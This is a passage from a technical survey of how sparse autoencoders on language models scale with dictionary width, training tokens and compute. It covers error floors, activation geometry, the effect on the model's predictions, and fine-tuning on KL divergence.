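Lowering error takes even more compute than these figures indicate, because error falls slowly with width. Halving the reducible error for GPT-4 with 32 active latents takes about 71 times as many latents, which require about 16 times as many tokens and 1,100 times the compute. For GPT-2 small, the same calculation gives about 70 times the compute. The GPT-4 figure is rough because the fits behind it are noisy. If the token exponent were 0.55 or 0.75 instead of 0.65, the figure would be about 740 or 1,700 times the compute.

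The learning rate may explain much of the growth in training tokens. The largest rate that converges falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a wider SAE has to take smaller steps. If the weights had to move about as far at every width, training length would grow roughly as $\sqrt{n}$, which is most of the observed increase.

The token exponent can't stay at 0.65 as width grows indefinitely. Each token activates only $k$ latents, and training on it mostly updates those latents. A latent therefore learns from about $kT/n$ tokens on average, which shrinks as $n^{-0.35}$ if $T$ grows as $n^{0.65}$. Gao and colleagues point out that this number would eventually approach zero, which would leave each latent with too few examples to learn a direction. If tokens had to grow in proportion to width, compute would grow as $n^2$, so ten times the latents would need 100 times the compute.

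At current widths, latents still get many training examples on average. OpenAI's 16-million-latent SAE, with 32 latents active per token and 40 billion training tokens, would give each latent an average of about 76,000 examples. But a rare latent that fires once in 10 million tokens would have had only about 4,000.

Gao and colleagues note that an SAE with infinitely many latents pointing in random directions would need no training, because some latent would already match any activation. This could keep the exponent very slightly below 1, but they doubt that it matters at realistic widths.

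Some evidence suggests that data needs grow faster than $n^{0.65}$ on Llama. Koriagin and colleagues measured how many distinct activations an SAE needs if it can train on them repeatedly. At their largest budget, an SAE with 16,000 latents needed 20 million activations to come within 0.005 of the best error, and one with 128,000 latents needed 160 million. The number needed therefore grew in proportion to width, but they tested only successive doublings of the data, so the true exponent could be anywhere from about 0.67 to 1.33. The number of distinct activations also differs from the number of tokens to convergence, because repeated activations still count towards training length and compute.

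### What the laboratories do in practice

Google DeepMind increased training tokens for Gemma Scope much more slowly with dictionary size than OpenAI's convergence law implies. Lieberum and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on 4 billion tokens, intermediate sizes on 8 billion, and dictionaries of about a million latents on 16 billion. Tokens therefore increased fourfold as latents increased 64-fold, whereas $n^{0.65}$ implies a 15-fold increase, to about 60 billion tokens. The team also used one learning rate throughout, although the $1/\sqrt{n}$ rule implies that the largest stable rate at a million latents is one-eighth of the rate at 16,384.

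That doesn't prove that the widest Gemma Scope dictionaries were undertrained. The narrow ones may have had far more data than they needed, since training with 16,000 latents on Llama brought little improvement after 640 million tokens. But if the widest were undertrained, width exponents fitted to Gemma Scope are too low.

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) largely kept this training method, including the single learning rate, for dictionaries of 16,000 to a million latents on the newer Gemma 3 models. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) still recommends setting the number of steps and the learning rate from scaling laws, but gives no exponents. Anthropic's researchers had by then switched to JumpReLU and a different sparsity penalty, so the 2024 fits may no longer apply.

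Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends which trained dictionary to choose based on its intended use. For most people who want to find or steer particular behaviours, it recommends 262,000 latents with 30 to 60 active, though it says 16,000 or 65,000 latents may also be useful. For tracing how latents in different layers affect one another, it suggests that 16,000 may be better, because that analysis can become very computationally demanding at greater widths.

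## Why does the curve flatten, and why does it differ between layers?

The curve flattens because part of the reconstruction error barely responds to extra latents. Researchers disagree about what this part is. It could be noise in the activations, mistakes the SAE makes with the latents it already has, or curved structure that a dictionary of straight directions approximates badly. Its size varies with depth. In Google DeepMind's Gemma 2 models, extra latents help least at the layers where the activations curve most. This is a correlation, and nobody has shown that any of the error would remain with an infinitely wide dictionary.

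### Who trained the dictionaries and who fitted the law

To compare layers, researchers need SAEs of several widths at many layers of one model. Gemma Scope provides them, but for most layers its residual-stream SAEs come in only two widths.

| Subject model | Every layer | One middle layer | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) | 16,000 and 65,000 | Every doubling from 16,000 to 1 million (layer 12) | 1 million (layers 5, 12 and 19) |
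| Gemma 2 9B (42 layers) | 16,000 and 131,000 | Every doubling from 16,000 to 1 million (layer 20) | 1 million (layers 9, 20 and 31) |
| Gemma 2 27B (46 layers) | None | None | 131,000 (layers 10, 22 and 34) |

Lieberum and colleagues trained several SAEs at each layer and width, using different sparsity penalties. The widest SAEs were trained on only four times as many tokens as the narrowest. The researchers plotted delta loss against L0 for each width and observed that wider SAEs reconstruct better at the same sparsity, but they did not fit a scaling law.

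McDougall and colleagues didn't fit a width law either, but Gemma Scope 2 has a more even grid. It includes residual-stream SAEs with 16,000 and 256,000 latents at every layer of five Gemma 3 models. Four layers of each model also have SAEs with 64,000 and 1 million latents. Those 20 layers, with four widths each, would be a good basis for fitting floors. However, the team used a Matryoshka loss, which trains nested prefixes of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on their own, so a law fitted to these SAEs might differ from that of an ordinary SAE.

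Zaher and colleagues, mainly at the University of Queensland, made the layer-by-layer fits to the original Gemma Scope and had no control over its training. They used all 844 residual-stream SAEs for the 2B and 9B models, covering 68 layers. They measured each SAE's error on web text, leaving out the 5% of tokens with the highest errors and the 5% with the lowest because a few activation vectors of unusual length would otherwise have dominated the average. They then interpolated between SAEs to compare widths at equal sparsity.

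With only two widths for most layers, they fitted OpenAI's formula without an error floor, so the exponents describe how fast total error falls over the available widths.

### Exponents across 68 layers

With 50 active latents, the exponent starts high near the input and falls to a low point in the middle layers. It then rises to a peak about five sixths of the way through the model and drops again in the last layers. Zaher and colleagues plot this profile and give exponents for three layers of the 2B model, ranging from 0.12 to 0.23. Quadrupling the width cuts the error by 27% at an exponent of 0.23, but by only 15% at 0.12. In the first two layers of the 9B model, the wider dictionary had a higher error than the narrower one.

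The peak exponent is close to GPT-4's 0.181, but GPT-4's value comes from a fit with a floor. When Zaher and colleagues added a floor at three layers of the 2B model, the exponents rose to between 0.38 and 0.40, about twice GPT-4's.

Those three layers also suggest that the flattening differs with depth because the floor differs in size. When the formula includes a floor, the three exponents are nearly equal, so the reducible part of the error falls at almost the same rate in each layer. In the layer whose curve flattens most, quadrupling the width cuts the reducible part by about 43% but the total error by only 15%. The reducible part is therefore only about 36% of the error at the narrower width, and the floor is the other 64%. The same calculation for the layer whose curve flattens least gives a floor of about a third of the error.

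Zaher and colleagues could fit a floor at only six layers, three in each model. In both models, the layers with higher floors also had more curved activations and higher intrinsic dimension. With three layers per model, this ordering could easily be a coincidence.

The fitting procedure also slightly favours a floor. Before fitting, it discarded points where error rose or the slope steepened as width increased. It kept 91% of the points, but most of the discarded ones were at the two largest widths, which matter most for estimating a floor. The million-latent SAEs may also be undertrained, which would explain some of the apparent floor.

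### Measuring the shape of activations

A layer of Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, but its activations don't fill that space evenly. Zaher and colleagues treat them as lying near a manifold, which is a smooth curve or surface of any number of dimensions. They measured two main properties of it:

- Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which a point can move while staying on the surface. A bent wire in a room has intrinsic dimension 1, although the room has three dimensions. The estimate uses the distances from each activation to its two nearest neighbours, and comes to between 15 and 26 at the six layers with fitted floors.
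- Curvature is how quickly the surface bends away from a flat approximation. The researchers fitted a flat plane to the 30 nearest neighbours of each activation, then to the nearest 200. If the plane misses more of the variation in the larger neighbourhood, the surface is bending.

Curvature and intrinsic dimension were measured on different text from that used for reconstruction error. Curvature alone accounts for 98% of the variation in the exponent between layers of the 2B model and 93% in the 9B model. Intrinsic dimension alone accounts for 88% and 81%, respectively. The relationship with curvature also transfers between models. A formula fitted to the 2B model explains 92% of the variation in the 9B model, and one fitted to the 9B model explains 97% of the variation in the 2B model.

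But almost everything about a language model changes smoothly with depth, so many unrelated quantities would correlate with the exponent. To check this, Zaher and colleagues divided the layers into four blocks of adjacent layers and predicted the exponents in each block from the other blocks, excluding the layers next to it. The table shows the share of variation explained when fitting all the layers, and then when predicting the left-out blocks. A negative number means the prediction was worse than using the average exponent for every layer.

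| Predictor | 2B, fitted | 2B, left out | 9B, fitted | 9B, left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic curve in depth | 0.93 | −0.29 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| Curvature | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Dimension and curvature | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

Geometry clearly predicts better than depth on layers left out of the fit. But the comparison slightly favors geometry, because a depth curve has to extrapolate into the missing block, while geometry uses a new measurement from each missing layer. Any measured quantity that tracks how hard a layer is to reconstruct would have the same advantage. Once the researchers accounted for depth with a flexible curve, geometry couldn't predict the remaining variation. Both models belong to the same family, so repeating the test on Llama or Qwen would be useful.

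### 150 artificial surfaces

In Gemma, intrinsic dimension and curvature rise and fall together, so Zaher and colleagues built 150 artificial surfaces in which they vary independently. Each point on a surface comes from a random vector $z$ with $d$ entries:

$$x(z) = Uz + \frac{a}{\sqrt{m}} \sum_{j=1}^{m} v_j \cos(w_j^\top z + \phi_j)$$

The first term places a flat $d$-dimensional sheet in 128-dimensional space. The second term bends the sheet in $m = 256$ random directions, by an amount that depends on $a$. The researchers chose $d$ between 4 and 16 and left 13 sheets flat. For each sheet, they trained TopK SAEs with 32 active latents at five widths from 256 to 4,096. They used the same stopping rule at every width, which avoids the unequal token budgets of Gemma Scope.

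The SAEs reconstructed the flat sheets almost perfectly, with errors below 0.00002. On the curved sheets, intrinsic dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in how fast error fell with width, and curvature alone explained 9%. Curvature explained 51% of the variation in the error remaining at 4,096 latents, and dimension explained 23%.

These percentages apply only to surfaces with at least seven dimensions. Near any point, a $d$-dimensional surface can bend into at most $d(d+1)/2$ directions beyond its own $d$. A six-dimensional surface therefore needs at most 6 + 21 = 27 directions, which 32 active latents can cover, but a seven-dimensional one can need 7 + 28 = 35.

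Zaher and colleagues attribute the remaining error to curvature. A few active latents can only span a flat region, and a curved surface bends away from it. They argue that this error persists even with infinitely many latents when $k$ is too small to cover the extra directions the surface bends into.

That last step seems wrong. As latents become denser, each patch can cover a smaller area, and a smaller area of a curved surface is closer to flat. In the extreme, one latent per activation gives perfect reconstruction. A rough calculation suggests a slow decline. To cover a $d$-dimensional surface with $n$ patches, each patch needs a diameter proportional to $n^{-1/d}$. The gap between a patch and the surface is proportional to the curvature times the square of that diameter, so:

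$$\text{squared error} \;\propto\; (\text{curvature})^2 \times n^{-4/d}$$

With 20 dimensions, the exponent is 0.2. Real SAEs may not place their latents this efficiently. Still, the calculation reproduces the experimental pattern without a floor, with dimension controlling the rate and curvature controlling the height of the curve. A high error at 4,096 latents could mean either a high floor or a curve that is higher everywhere. Zaher and colleagues acknowledge that the error at 4,096 latents isn't the same as the error at infinite width, and they leave open whether a floor exists there in real models.

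### Noise that no dictionary can compress

Gao and colleagues had suggested a simpler cause in their work on GPT-4. Activations might mix components with different amounts of structure, and some of those components might be pure Gaussian noise.

A dictionary is efficient when the same patterns recur, because one latent can then serve many tokens. Noise has no recurring patterns, so each token's noise points in a new direction that a fixed set of latents will rarely match well. According to Zaher and colleagues, OpenAI trained SAEs on Gaussian noise with 768 dimensions, as many as GPT-2 small has. The width exponent was 0.04, compared with about 0.26 on real GPT-2 small activations. At an exponent of 0.04, halving the error would take about 33 million times as many latents.

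If real activations contain some noise, the total error is the sum of one part that falls fairly quickly with width and another that hardly falls. With an exponent of 0.04, the noise part falls by only 15% over a 64-fold range of widths, so it looks like a constant. Zaher and colleagues compared four formulas, including a sum of two power laws and a power law plus a floor. The power law plus a floor scored best at five of the six layers, on a measure that penalises extra parameters. But such a small decline would be hard to detect with at most seven widths, so this is weak evidence against a slowly falling noise term.

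Noise isn't the only thing that can cause leftover error, because the artificial surfaces contain none and SAEs still reconstructed the curved ones poorly. Noise also doesn't explain why curvature predicts the exponent so well in Gemma, since Gaussian noise has very high intrinsic dimension but no curvature.

### Splitting the error into two parts

The error vector, which is the original activation minus the SAE's reconstruction, provides more direct evidence. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tried to predict this vector from the activation with a linear map. They used Gemma Scope and a similar set of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, fitting the map on 150,000 activations and testing it on another 97,000.

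A linear map can recover some kinds of SAE error from the activation but not others. If the dictionary has no latent for French text, for example, the missing component always lies along the same direction, so a linear map can recover it. But if the SAE has the right latents and activates the wrong ones, the error depends on which latents crossed their thresholds, which a linear map can't reproduce.

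The map explained 15% to 72% of the variation in the error, depending on the SAE, and explained less for wider dictionaries. Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the original activations, but this shrinkage doesn't fully account for the predicted error, which points in a substantially different direction from the activation.

At layer 12 of the 2B model and layer 20 of the 9B model, the nonlinear part of the error stayed roughly constant as width increased at a fixed sparsity. Nearly all the improvement came from the linear part. Engels and colleagues then fitted a curve to the total error, which levelled off somewhat above the nonlinear part. They concluded that the error probably has three components:

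| Component | Can a linear map predict it? | Effect of more latents |
|---|---|---|
| Features the dictionary hasn't learned | Mostly | It shrinks |
| Dense content that has no sparse description | Mostly | Little change |
| Errors the SAE introduces when representing features it has learned | Mostly not | Little change |

OpenAI's noise would belong in the middle row, so in this account it explains only part of the floor, and the rest comes from the SAE.

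To check their interpretation, Engels and colleagues treated an SAE's reconstructions as real activations, which gave them data with known features. They passed these through the SAE again, removing some latents and adding noise to either the inputs or the outputs. Their estimates of the dense component and the introduced errors had correlations of 0.98 and 0.90 with the corresponding noise. But when they built artificial activations from random directions, the method failed even without noise, so it depends on some property of the SAE's own directions that real features may not share.

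The two parts of the error differed only modestly in other tests. A new SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear part. If the nonlinear part consisted mostly of features that the first SAE had missed, a new SAE should have reconstructed it better, but both new SAEs reconstructed their targets poorly.

Replacing the encoder with a slower search for the best active latents, while keeping the decoder fixed, lowered the total error by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. So if that part consists of the SAE's own errors, the encoder's choice of latents probably isn't the main problem. The dictionary directions might be wrong, or a small number of linear directions might not be enough to reconstruct the activations. However, the search was greedy, and a better one might have lowered the error further.

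The nonlinear part of the error stayed constant as width increased at two layers, but fell somewhat at four others, where fewer SAEs were available. The two layers where it stayed constant are both in the middle of their models, where Zaher and colleagues also found that extra latents help less. Errors from approximating a curve with flat patches would probably count as nonlinear too, because they change direction from one patch to the next. The two studies may well be measuring some of the same error.

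### When latents pile onto one feature

A slow decline would be more worrying if it meant that new latents were going to the wrong places. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* investigates this possibility by treating training as the allocation of a limited budget of latents. Feature $i$ is present with probability $p_i$, and the SAE gives it $n_i$ latents. The best allocation minimises

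$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = n$$

where $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss on feature $i$, including the sparsity penalty. To write the total as a simple sum, the model assumes that each latent serves only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular directions. Both assumptions are false in real networks, where features interfere and latents sometimes take over cases from one another.

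If every feature is either on or off, one latent is enough to represent each. An SAE with $n$ latents does best by covering the $n$ most common features, so each extra latent covers a new one. If feature frequencies follow a power law, $p_i \propto i^{-(1+a)}$, the reducible loss falls as $n^{-a}$.

Some features aren't just on or off. A network might represent a cyclic concept as a circle, for example. Two straight directions span the plane of the circle, but an SAE can lower its loss slightly by using many latents, each covering a short arc, because fewer then have to fire at once. Suppose the loss on every feature falls as $n_i^{-b}$. The best allocation gives equal benefit from the last latent on each feature, so

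$$p_i\, n_i^{-(1+b)} = \text{constant}, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad n_i \propto i^{-(1+a)/(1+b)}$$

If $b > a$, extra latents on a common feature soon stop helping, and the number of features found grows in proportion to $n$. If $b < a$, the most common features keep a fixed share of the latents at any dictionary width. The number of features found then grows only as $n^{(1+b)/(1+a)}$, and the loss falls as $n^{-b}$. With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.05$, increasing the number of latents tenfold yields only five times as many features and cuts the loss by 11%.

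A single manifold feature can be enough to limit how many features an SAE finds. In a simulation where the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were on or off, an SAE with 100 million latents found just 3 million features.

### Are real SAEs in that regime?

Latents probably don't pile up on individual features in language models, but the evidence is thin. The value of $b$ depends on the shape of the features. The researchers trained SAEs on hollow spheres, where every point is the same distance from the centre. On spheres of six to eight dimensions, loss kept falling slowly up to at least 10,000 latents, with $b$ around 0.05. When they let the distance from the centre vary, as it would if a feature could be more or less intense, improvement stopped at about two latents per dimension, one for each end of each axis. They consider this case more realistic, and it is their strongest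 argument that latents don't pile up in practice.

Estimating $a$ is even harder. Scaling exponents for language models suggest 0.07 to 0.34, if one accepts a speculative link between a network's features and its scaling law. The other estimate comes from how often Gemma Scope latents fire. Sorted by frequency, the firing rates fall with slopes of −0.57 and −0.74 in two SAEs, which *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* interprets as $a$ between about 0.5 and 0.7. This seems mistaken, because the model defines the slope as $-(1+a)$. These measurements would then make $a$ negative over the range measured, and latents wouldn't pile up. The firing rates of latents may also differ a lot from the frequencies of the underlying features.

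If many latents covered a small curved feature, their directions would be close together. The researchers found few such neighbours in Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 12 of the 2B model. In some SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a near-duplicate, with a cosine similarity above 0.97. In the SAE they examined more closely, the near-duplicates were all dead. Near-duplicates were more common in an SAE on Inception-v1, an image model, but that SAE may simply have learned some latents twice.

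This check works best for features with few dimensions. If ten thousand directions were scattered over a sphere in eight dimensions, each would typically have a similarity of about 0.9 to its nearest neighbour, so a cut-off of 0.97 would miss most of them.

The argument from varying intensity also has a gap, because it assumes that the feature occupies only a few dimensions, which a few latents can span. Some low-dimensional features may ripple through many dimensions, and the researchers don't know how SAEs would handle those. The artificial surfaces of Zaher and colleagues are fairly similar to such features. They have at most 16 intrinsic dimensions but bend through a space of 128. A basis for the whole space could need up to 128 active latents, and the SAEs had only 32. Error on those surfaces continued to depend on width, so rippled features could absorb many latents even if simple spheres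 don't.

### What each explanation predicts for a wider dictionary

Suppose the hard-to-reduce part of the error is 0.20 at one million latents. If training converges and each exponent still holds, the explanations give different values for it at 64 million.

| What the stubborn error consists of | Assumed exponent | Error at 64 million latents |
|---|---|---|
| Dense content and the SAE's own errors, both constant | 0 | 0.20 |
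| Gaussian noise | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Common features shaped like hollow spheres | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| A 20-dimensional curved surface, covered efficiently | 0.20 | 0.09 |

The last row comes from the rough calculation above and is probably optimistic. The sphere exponent describes a loss that includes the sparsity penalty, so it may not hold exactly for reconstruction error.

The first three rows would be very hard to tell apart by error alone, because they differ by at most 0.04 and training a 64-fold wider SAE to convergence takes a great deal of compute. But they differ in what they imply about the new latents. If the error that persists is noise or a constant, new latents can still represent features that the dictionary lacks, even while total error barely falls. If common features are taking up the added capacity, most new latents divide up concepts that the narrower dictionary already covered.

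## Does a wider dictionary preserve the model's predictions better?

Gao and colleagues found that, at a fixed sparsity, widening the dictionary reduces both reconstruction error and the damage an SAE does to the subject model's predictions. But the damage is still large at the greatest widths. With OpenAI's 16-million-latent SAE in place, GPT-4 predicts text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute. A short extra round of training can also remove 20–50% of the damage without adding latents.

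### Running the model on reconstructed activations

The substitution test compares the subject model's normal predictions with the ones it makes when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation at one layer. Delta loss depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the probabilities of every token $v$ in the vocabulary:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_v P(v)\,\ln\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

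Here $P$ is the normal prediction and $Q$ is the prediction with the SAE in place. Suppose the model normally gives "cat" a probability of 0.5, "dog" 0.4 and "car" 0.1, and the SAE swaps the probabilities of "dog" and "car". If the next token is "cat", the delta loss is zero, but the KL divergence is 0.42.

If the model's probabilities matched the true frequencies of next tokens, the increase in loss and the KL divergence would agree on average. They can disagree when the model predicts the text poorly. Lieberum and colleagues found that inserting an SAE sometimes lowered the loss of a chat-tuned Gemma 2 model on users' messages, which chat training doesn't teach a model to predict. The SAE hadn't improved the model, and its changes to the predictions would have counted as damage under KL divergence.

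The test also works outside language. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026) uses KL divergence to check SAEs on a transformer that models the course of diseases.

### Why predictions improve as reconstruction error falls

When Gao and colleagues varied the width of their SAEs while holding the number of active latents fixed, reconstruction error had a clean power-law relationship with both KL divergence and delta loss.

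A rough calculation shows why one might expect this. Let $\delta = \hat{x} - x$ be the SAE's error on one token. KL divergence is zero when $\delta$ is zero and can't go below zero, so for small errors it grows with the square of the error:

$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top F\,\delta$$

The matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the predictions are to changes in each direction. If a wider dictionary shrinks the errors without changing their mix of directions, KL divergence falls in proportion to the squared error. Real SAE errors may be too large for this approximation, so the exponent relating KL divergence to squared error may not be exactly one.

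Widening the dictionary can't reduce reconstruction error below a certain floor, so if the damage to predictions is proportional to that error, it has a floor too. Under that assumption, OpenAI's formula for GPT-4 with 32 active latents implies that widening from 131,072 to 16 million latents would cut the damage by 29%, and that no width would cut it by much more than half.

Google DeepMind's wider dictionaries also preserved predictions better. When Lieberum and colleagues widened the dictionary from 16,000 to 524,000 latents in the middle of Gemma 2 9B, delta loss at a given L0 fell. McDougall and colleagues found that more latents and a higher L0 each helped on Gemma 3 1B.

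However, the tokens that a narrow dictionary reconstructs worst mostly remain the worst for a wide one. Engels and colleagues found that they could predict a large SAE's error on each token fairly well by multiplying a smaller SAE's error on that token by a constant.

### Equal errors can do unequal damage

The matrix $F$ also explains how two SAEs with the same reconstruction error can damage predictions by different amounts. Suppose the sensitivity is 4 in one direction and 0.04 in another. An error of squared length 0.1 gives a KL divergence of 0.2 in the first direction and 0.002 in the second. Ordinary SAE training penalizes both errors equally.

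Gao and colleagues found that, with 128 active latents and equal reconstruction error, TopK SAEs had lower delta loss than SAEs with other activation functions. This held on GPT-2 small and GPT-4, although they were less confident in the GPT-4 runs. Correcting the values of the active latents lowered both reconstruction error and next-token loss, but ReLU SAEs still did worse than TopK SAEs.

The relationship also stops holding if someone changes k after training. A TopK SAE reconstructs slightly better when it can use a few more latents than it did in training. With many more, its reconstruction error gets substantially worse, but next-token loss is affected less. A power law fitted across normally trained SAEs would therefore overestimate the increase in next-token loss.

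Changing the subject model can have a similar effect. Lieberum and colleagues applied SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B to the chat-tuned version. On the chat model's own responses, these SAEs raised the loss only slightly more than SAEs trained on the chat model did, but the gap in reconstruction error was larger. Lieberum and colleagues speculate that chat training adds some new features that matter little for predicting the next token.

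Training length matters when comparing widths because wide SAEs need more tokens. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, a research log from 2026, describes TopK SAEs with eight active latents on Pythia-70M, a small open language model. Increasing training from 10 million to 50 million tokens lowered reconstruction error by 29%, from 0.193 to 0.137, but halved the rise in loss, from 66% to 33%. These results come from single training runs with noisy loss estimates, but they suggest that an undertrained dictionary can harm the model's predictions considerably more than its reconstruction error would imply.

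### 98.2% of the loss, or 10% of the compute

The same SAE can look nearly perfect or quite poor depending on the baseline. Gao and colleagues report that their 16-million-latent SAE recovers 98.2% of GPT-4's loss relative to setting the activation to zero. They prefer to measure the loss by the pretraining compute a language model would need to match it. By that measure, GPT-4 with the SAE in place is equivalent to a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

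Both figures can be true because zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much, and because language models improve slowly with compute. In the earlier example, where the loss was 2.0 normally and 12.0 with zeros, recovering 98.2% would leave a delta loss of 0.18, or 9% of the normal loss. In early scaling laws for language models, ten times the compute lowered the loss by about 10%. A 9% rise therefore undoes most of the gain from a tenfold increase in compute, even though it is just 1.8% of the rise caused by zeroing.

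The compute comparison is much more informative for anyone hoping to explain GPT-4's behaviour through the dictionary. The last 90% of GPT-4's compute presumably gave it many of the abilities that people most want to understand. But an average loss doesn't show which predictions got worse, so we can't conclude that the SAE removes exactly those abilities. The SAE also wasn't trained to convergence, so a longer run at the same width would probably do better. The figure is for an SAE at a single layer, and replacing activations at several layers would probably make the predictions worse still.

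Reconstruction error has a baseline problem of its own, because it divides by the variance of the activations, and that differs between models. The same research log compares the middle layers of two Pythia models, again with eight active latents:

| Subject model | Variance of activations | Squared error | Reconstruction error | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 227 | 44 | 0.19 | 66% |
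| Pythia-410M | 4,131 | 161 | 0.04 | 77% |

The SAE on the larger model has almost four times the squared error, but the variance is 18 times larger, so its reconstruction error as a fraction of variance is about five times lower. The two rises in loss are too noisy to rank, though they show no sign of a fivefold improvement.

In the log's main comparison of these layers, which used short training runs, loss rose more on the larger model at all six sparsity levels. The log includes longer runs on both models only for 32 active latents. There, increasing the training tokens from 10 million to 100 million reduced the rise in loss to 10% on the smaller model and 8% on the larger one, reversing their order. At least part of the original pattern therefore came from short training.

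### Small errors in the residual stream do more harm

Gemma Scope includes SAEs on three parts of each layer: the residual stream, the output of the attention heads, and the output of the MLP, a block that processes each token separately. Lieberum and colleagues found that reconstruction error was similar at all three, but delta loss was consistently higher for the residual stream. McDougall and colleagues found the same on Gemma 3.

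Lieberum and colleagues suggest that this is because earlier layers can affect later ones only through the residual stream. An attention or MLP block adds a small amount to that stream, so even a large relative error in its output changes the total little. For example, if an MLP's output is a tenth as long as the residual stream, a reconstruction error of 0.2 in that output has a squared length about 0.002 times the stream's. A reconstruction error of 0.2 in the stream itself has a squared length about 100 times larger.

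Low delta loss on an MLP SAE is weak evidence that its dictionary is good, because the subject model might have predicted nearly as well without that MLP. For the same reason, a comparison of widths has to keep the location fixed as well as the sparsity.

### Are SAE errors worse than random noise?

In 2024, Wes Gurnee reported a result that cast doubt on reconstruction error as a training target. Gurnee replaced GPT-2 small's activations with either SAE reconstructions or random points at the same distance from the original. In the residual stream, KL divergence was 2.2 to 4.5 times higher with the SAE reconstructions than with the random points. SAEs seemed to make systematic errors in directions that matter for the model's predictions, in which case reducing the error further might not improve those predictions much.

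Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, reproduced the gap but argued that the random baseline disturbed the model's predictions too little to be a fair comparison. Random noise is spread equally across all 768 dimensions, whereas real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. If the model's predictions depend little on the directions in which its activations barely vary, much of the noise won't affect them.

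For a fairer baseline, they took the difference between two other activations, rescaled it to the length of the SAE's error, and added it to the original activation. They did this with real activations and with artificial ones that had the same mean and covariance. KL divergence under these baselines was generally much closer to the SAE's. At layer 6 it was nearly the same, but the difference varied considerably between layers. Engels and colleagues say this follow-up work shows that the effect disappears, which is a little too strong given that variation.

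*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) supports the explanation with further evidence that GPT-2 is more sensitive to moving an activation towards another realistic activation than to moving it in a random direction.

SAE errors are probably about as harmful to the model's predictions as ordinary variation between activations. This is much less worrying than Gurnee's conclusion, but an SAE that had captured what the model uses would ideally leave errors that matter less than ordinary variation.

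Lee and Heimersheim compared SAEs by sparsity, not by width. At layer 6, errors from sparser SAEs damaged the model's predictions more than errors of the same length from denser ones. A wide, sparse dictionary could therefore have a lower reconstruction error than a narrow, denser one and still harm predictions more.

### Lowering delta loss without adding latents

If some errors matter more than others, one could train the SAE to avoid the harmful ones. Dan Braun and colleagues proposed end-to-end training in 2024. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) defines an end-to-end SAE as one that minimises the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the SAE, instead of reconstruction error. These SAEs tend to have large errors in directions that barely affect the model's predictions. When Lee and Heimersheim gradually increased the size of these errors,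 KL divergence stayed low at first and then rose sharply.

End-to-end training takes about four times as much compute as ordinary SAE training because every step has to run the subject model with and without the SAE and then compute gradients through the model. It also rules out shuffling stored activations or reusing them for several SAEs.

Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, showed that a short final phase gives most of the benefit. The SAE trains on reconstruction error as usual, then switches for the last 25 million tokens to

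$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha\, D_{\text{KL}}\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the current squared error divided by the current KL divergence. Resetting $\alpha$ on every batch gives the two terms equal weight and keeps the loss on its original scale, so the sparsity penalty and other settings still work.

This fine-tuning lowered delta loss by 20–50% at the same width. On Gemma 2 2B, with 65,000 latents and 500 million training tokens in total, it took about half as long as full end-to-end training and matched or beat it with 40, 80 or 160 active latents. With 20, it did worse, apparently because 25 million tokens of fine-tuning weren't enough.

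Matching the gain from fine-tuning by widening the dictionary could take many more latents. If delta loss is proportional to reconstruction error, OpenAI's formula implies that cutting delta loss by 20% on GPT-4 would take about 19 times as many latents, starting from 131,072 with 32 active. A 50% cut would bring the error almost to the formula's floor. This estimate combines results from different models, so the multiple is only illustrative, but fine-tuning is clearly the less compute-intensive first step.

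Much of the error that fine-tuning removes seems to be simple. Karvonen restricted the change in the SAE's weights to rank 2 (two pairs of vectors per weight matrix) and got more than half the gain. Adding a small linear correction after the SAE gave about 60% of the gain. Adding one to an already fine-tuned SAE helped almost no further, so the methods probably fix the same error. This error may overlap with the linearly predictable error that Engels and colleagues found, but nobody has tested that directly.

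McDougall and colleagues adopted the method for a few of the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs, with an adjustable weight on the KL term.

Lower delta loss doesn't necessarily mean better latents. When Karvonen fine-tuned on KL divergence alone, predictions were about as good as with the combined loss, but reconstruction was much worse. Later layers can sometimes produce the right prediction from the wrong activation. Benchmark scores after fine-tuning on the combined loss were also mixed. Karvonen expects the clearest benefit in circuit analysis, which traces how latents contribute to a particular output. Researchers doing this analysis have to include whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct as a separate "error node", which is often among the largest contributors.

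## Do wider dictionaries represent more concepts?

Wider dictionaries have latents for more concepts, and the concepts they add are mostly rarer ones. In Anthropic's tests, a dictionary with N live latents was more likely than not to have a latent for any concept that appeared at least once every N tokens or so. But some of the extra latents only subdivide what a narrower dictionary already covered. On GPT-2 small, where researchers have measured this most directly, most of the added latents seem to represent something the narrower dictionary missed. It is much less clear what happens at millions of latents.

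### How Anthropic tested coverage

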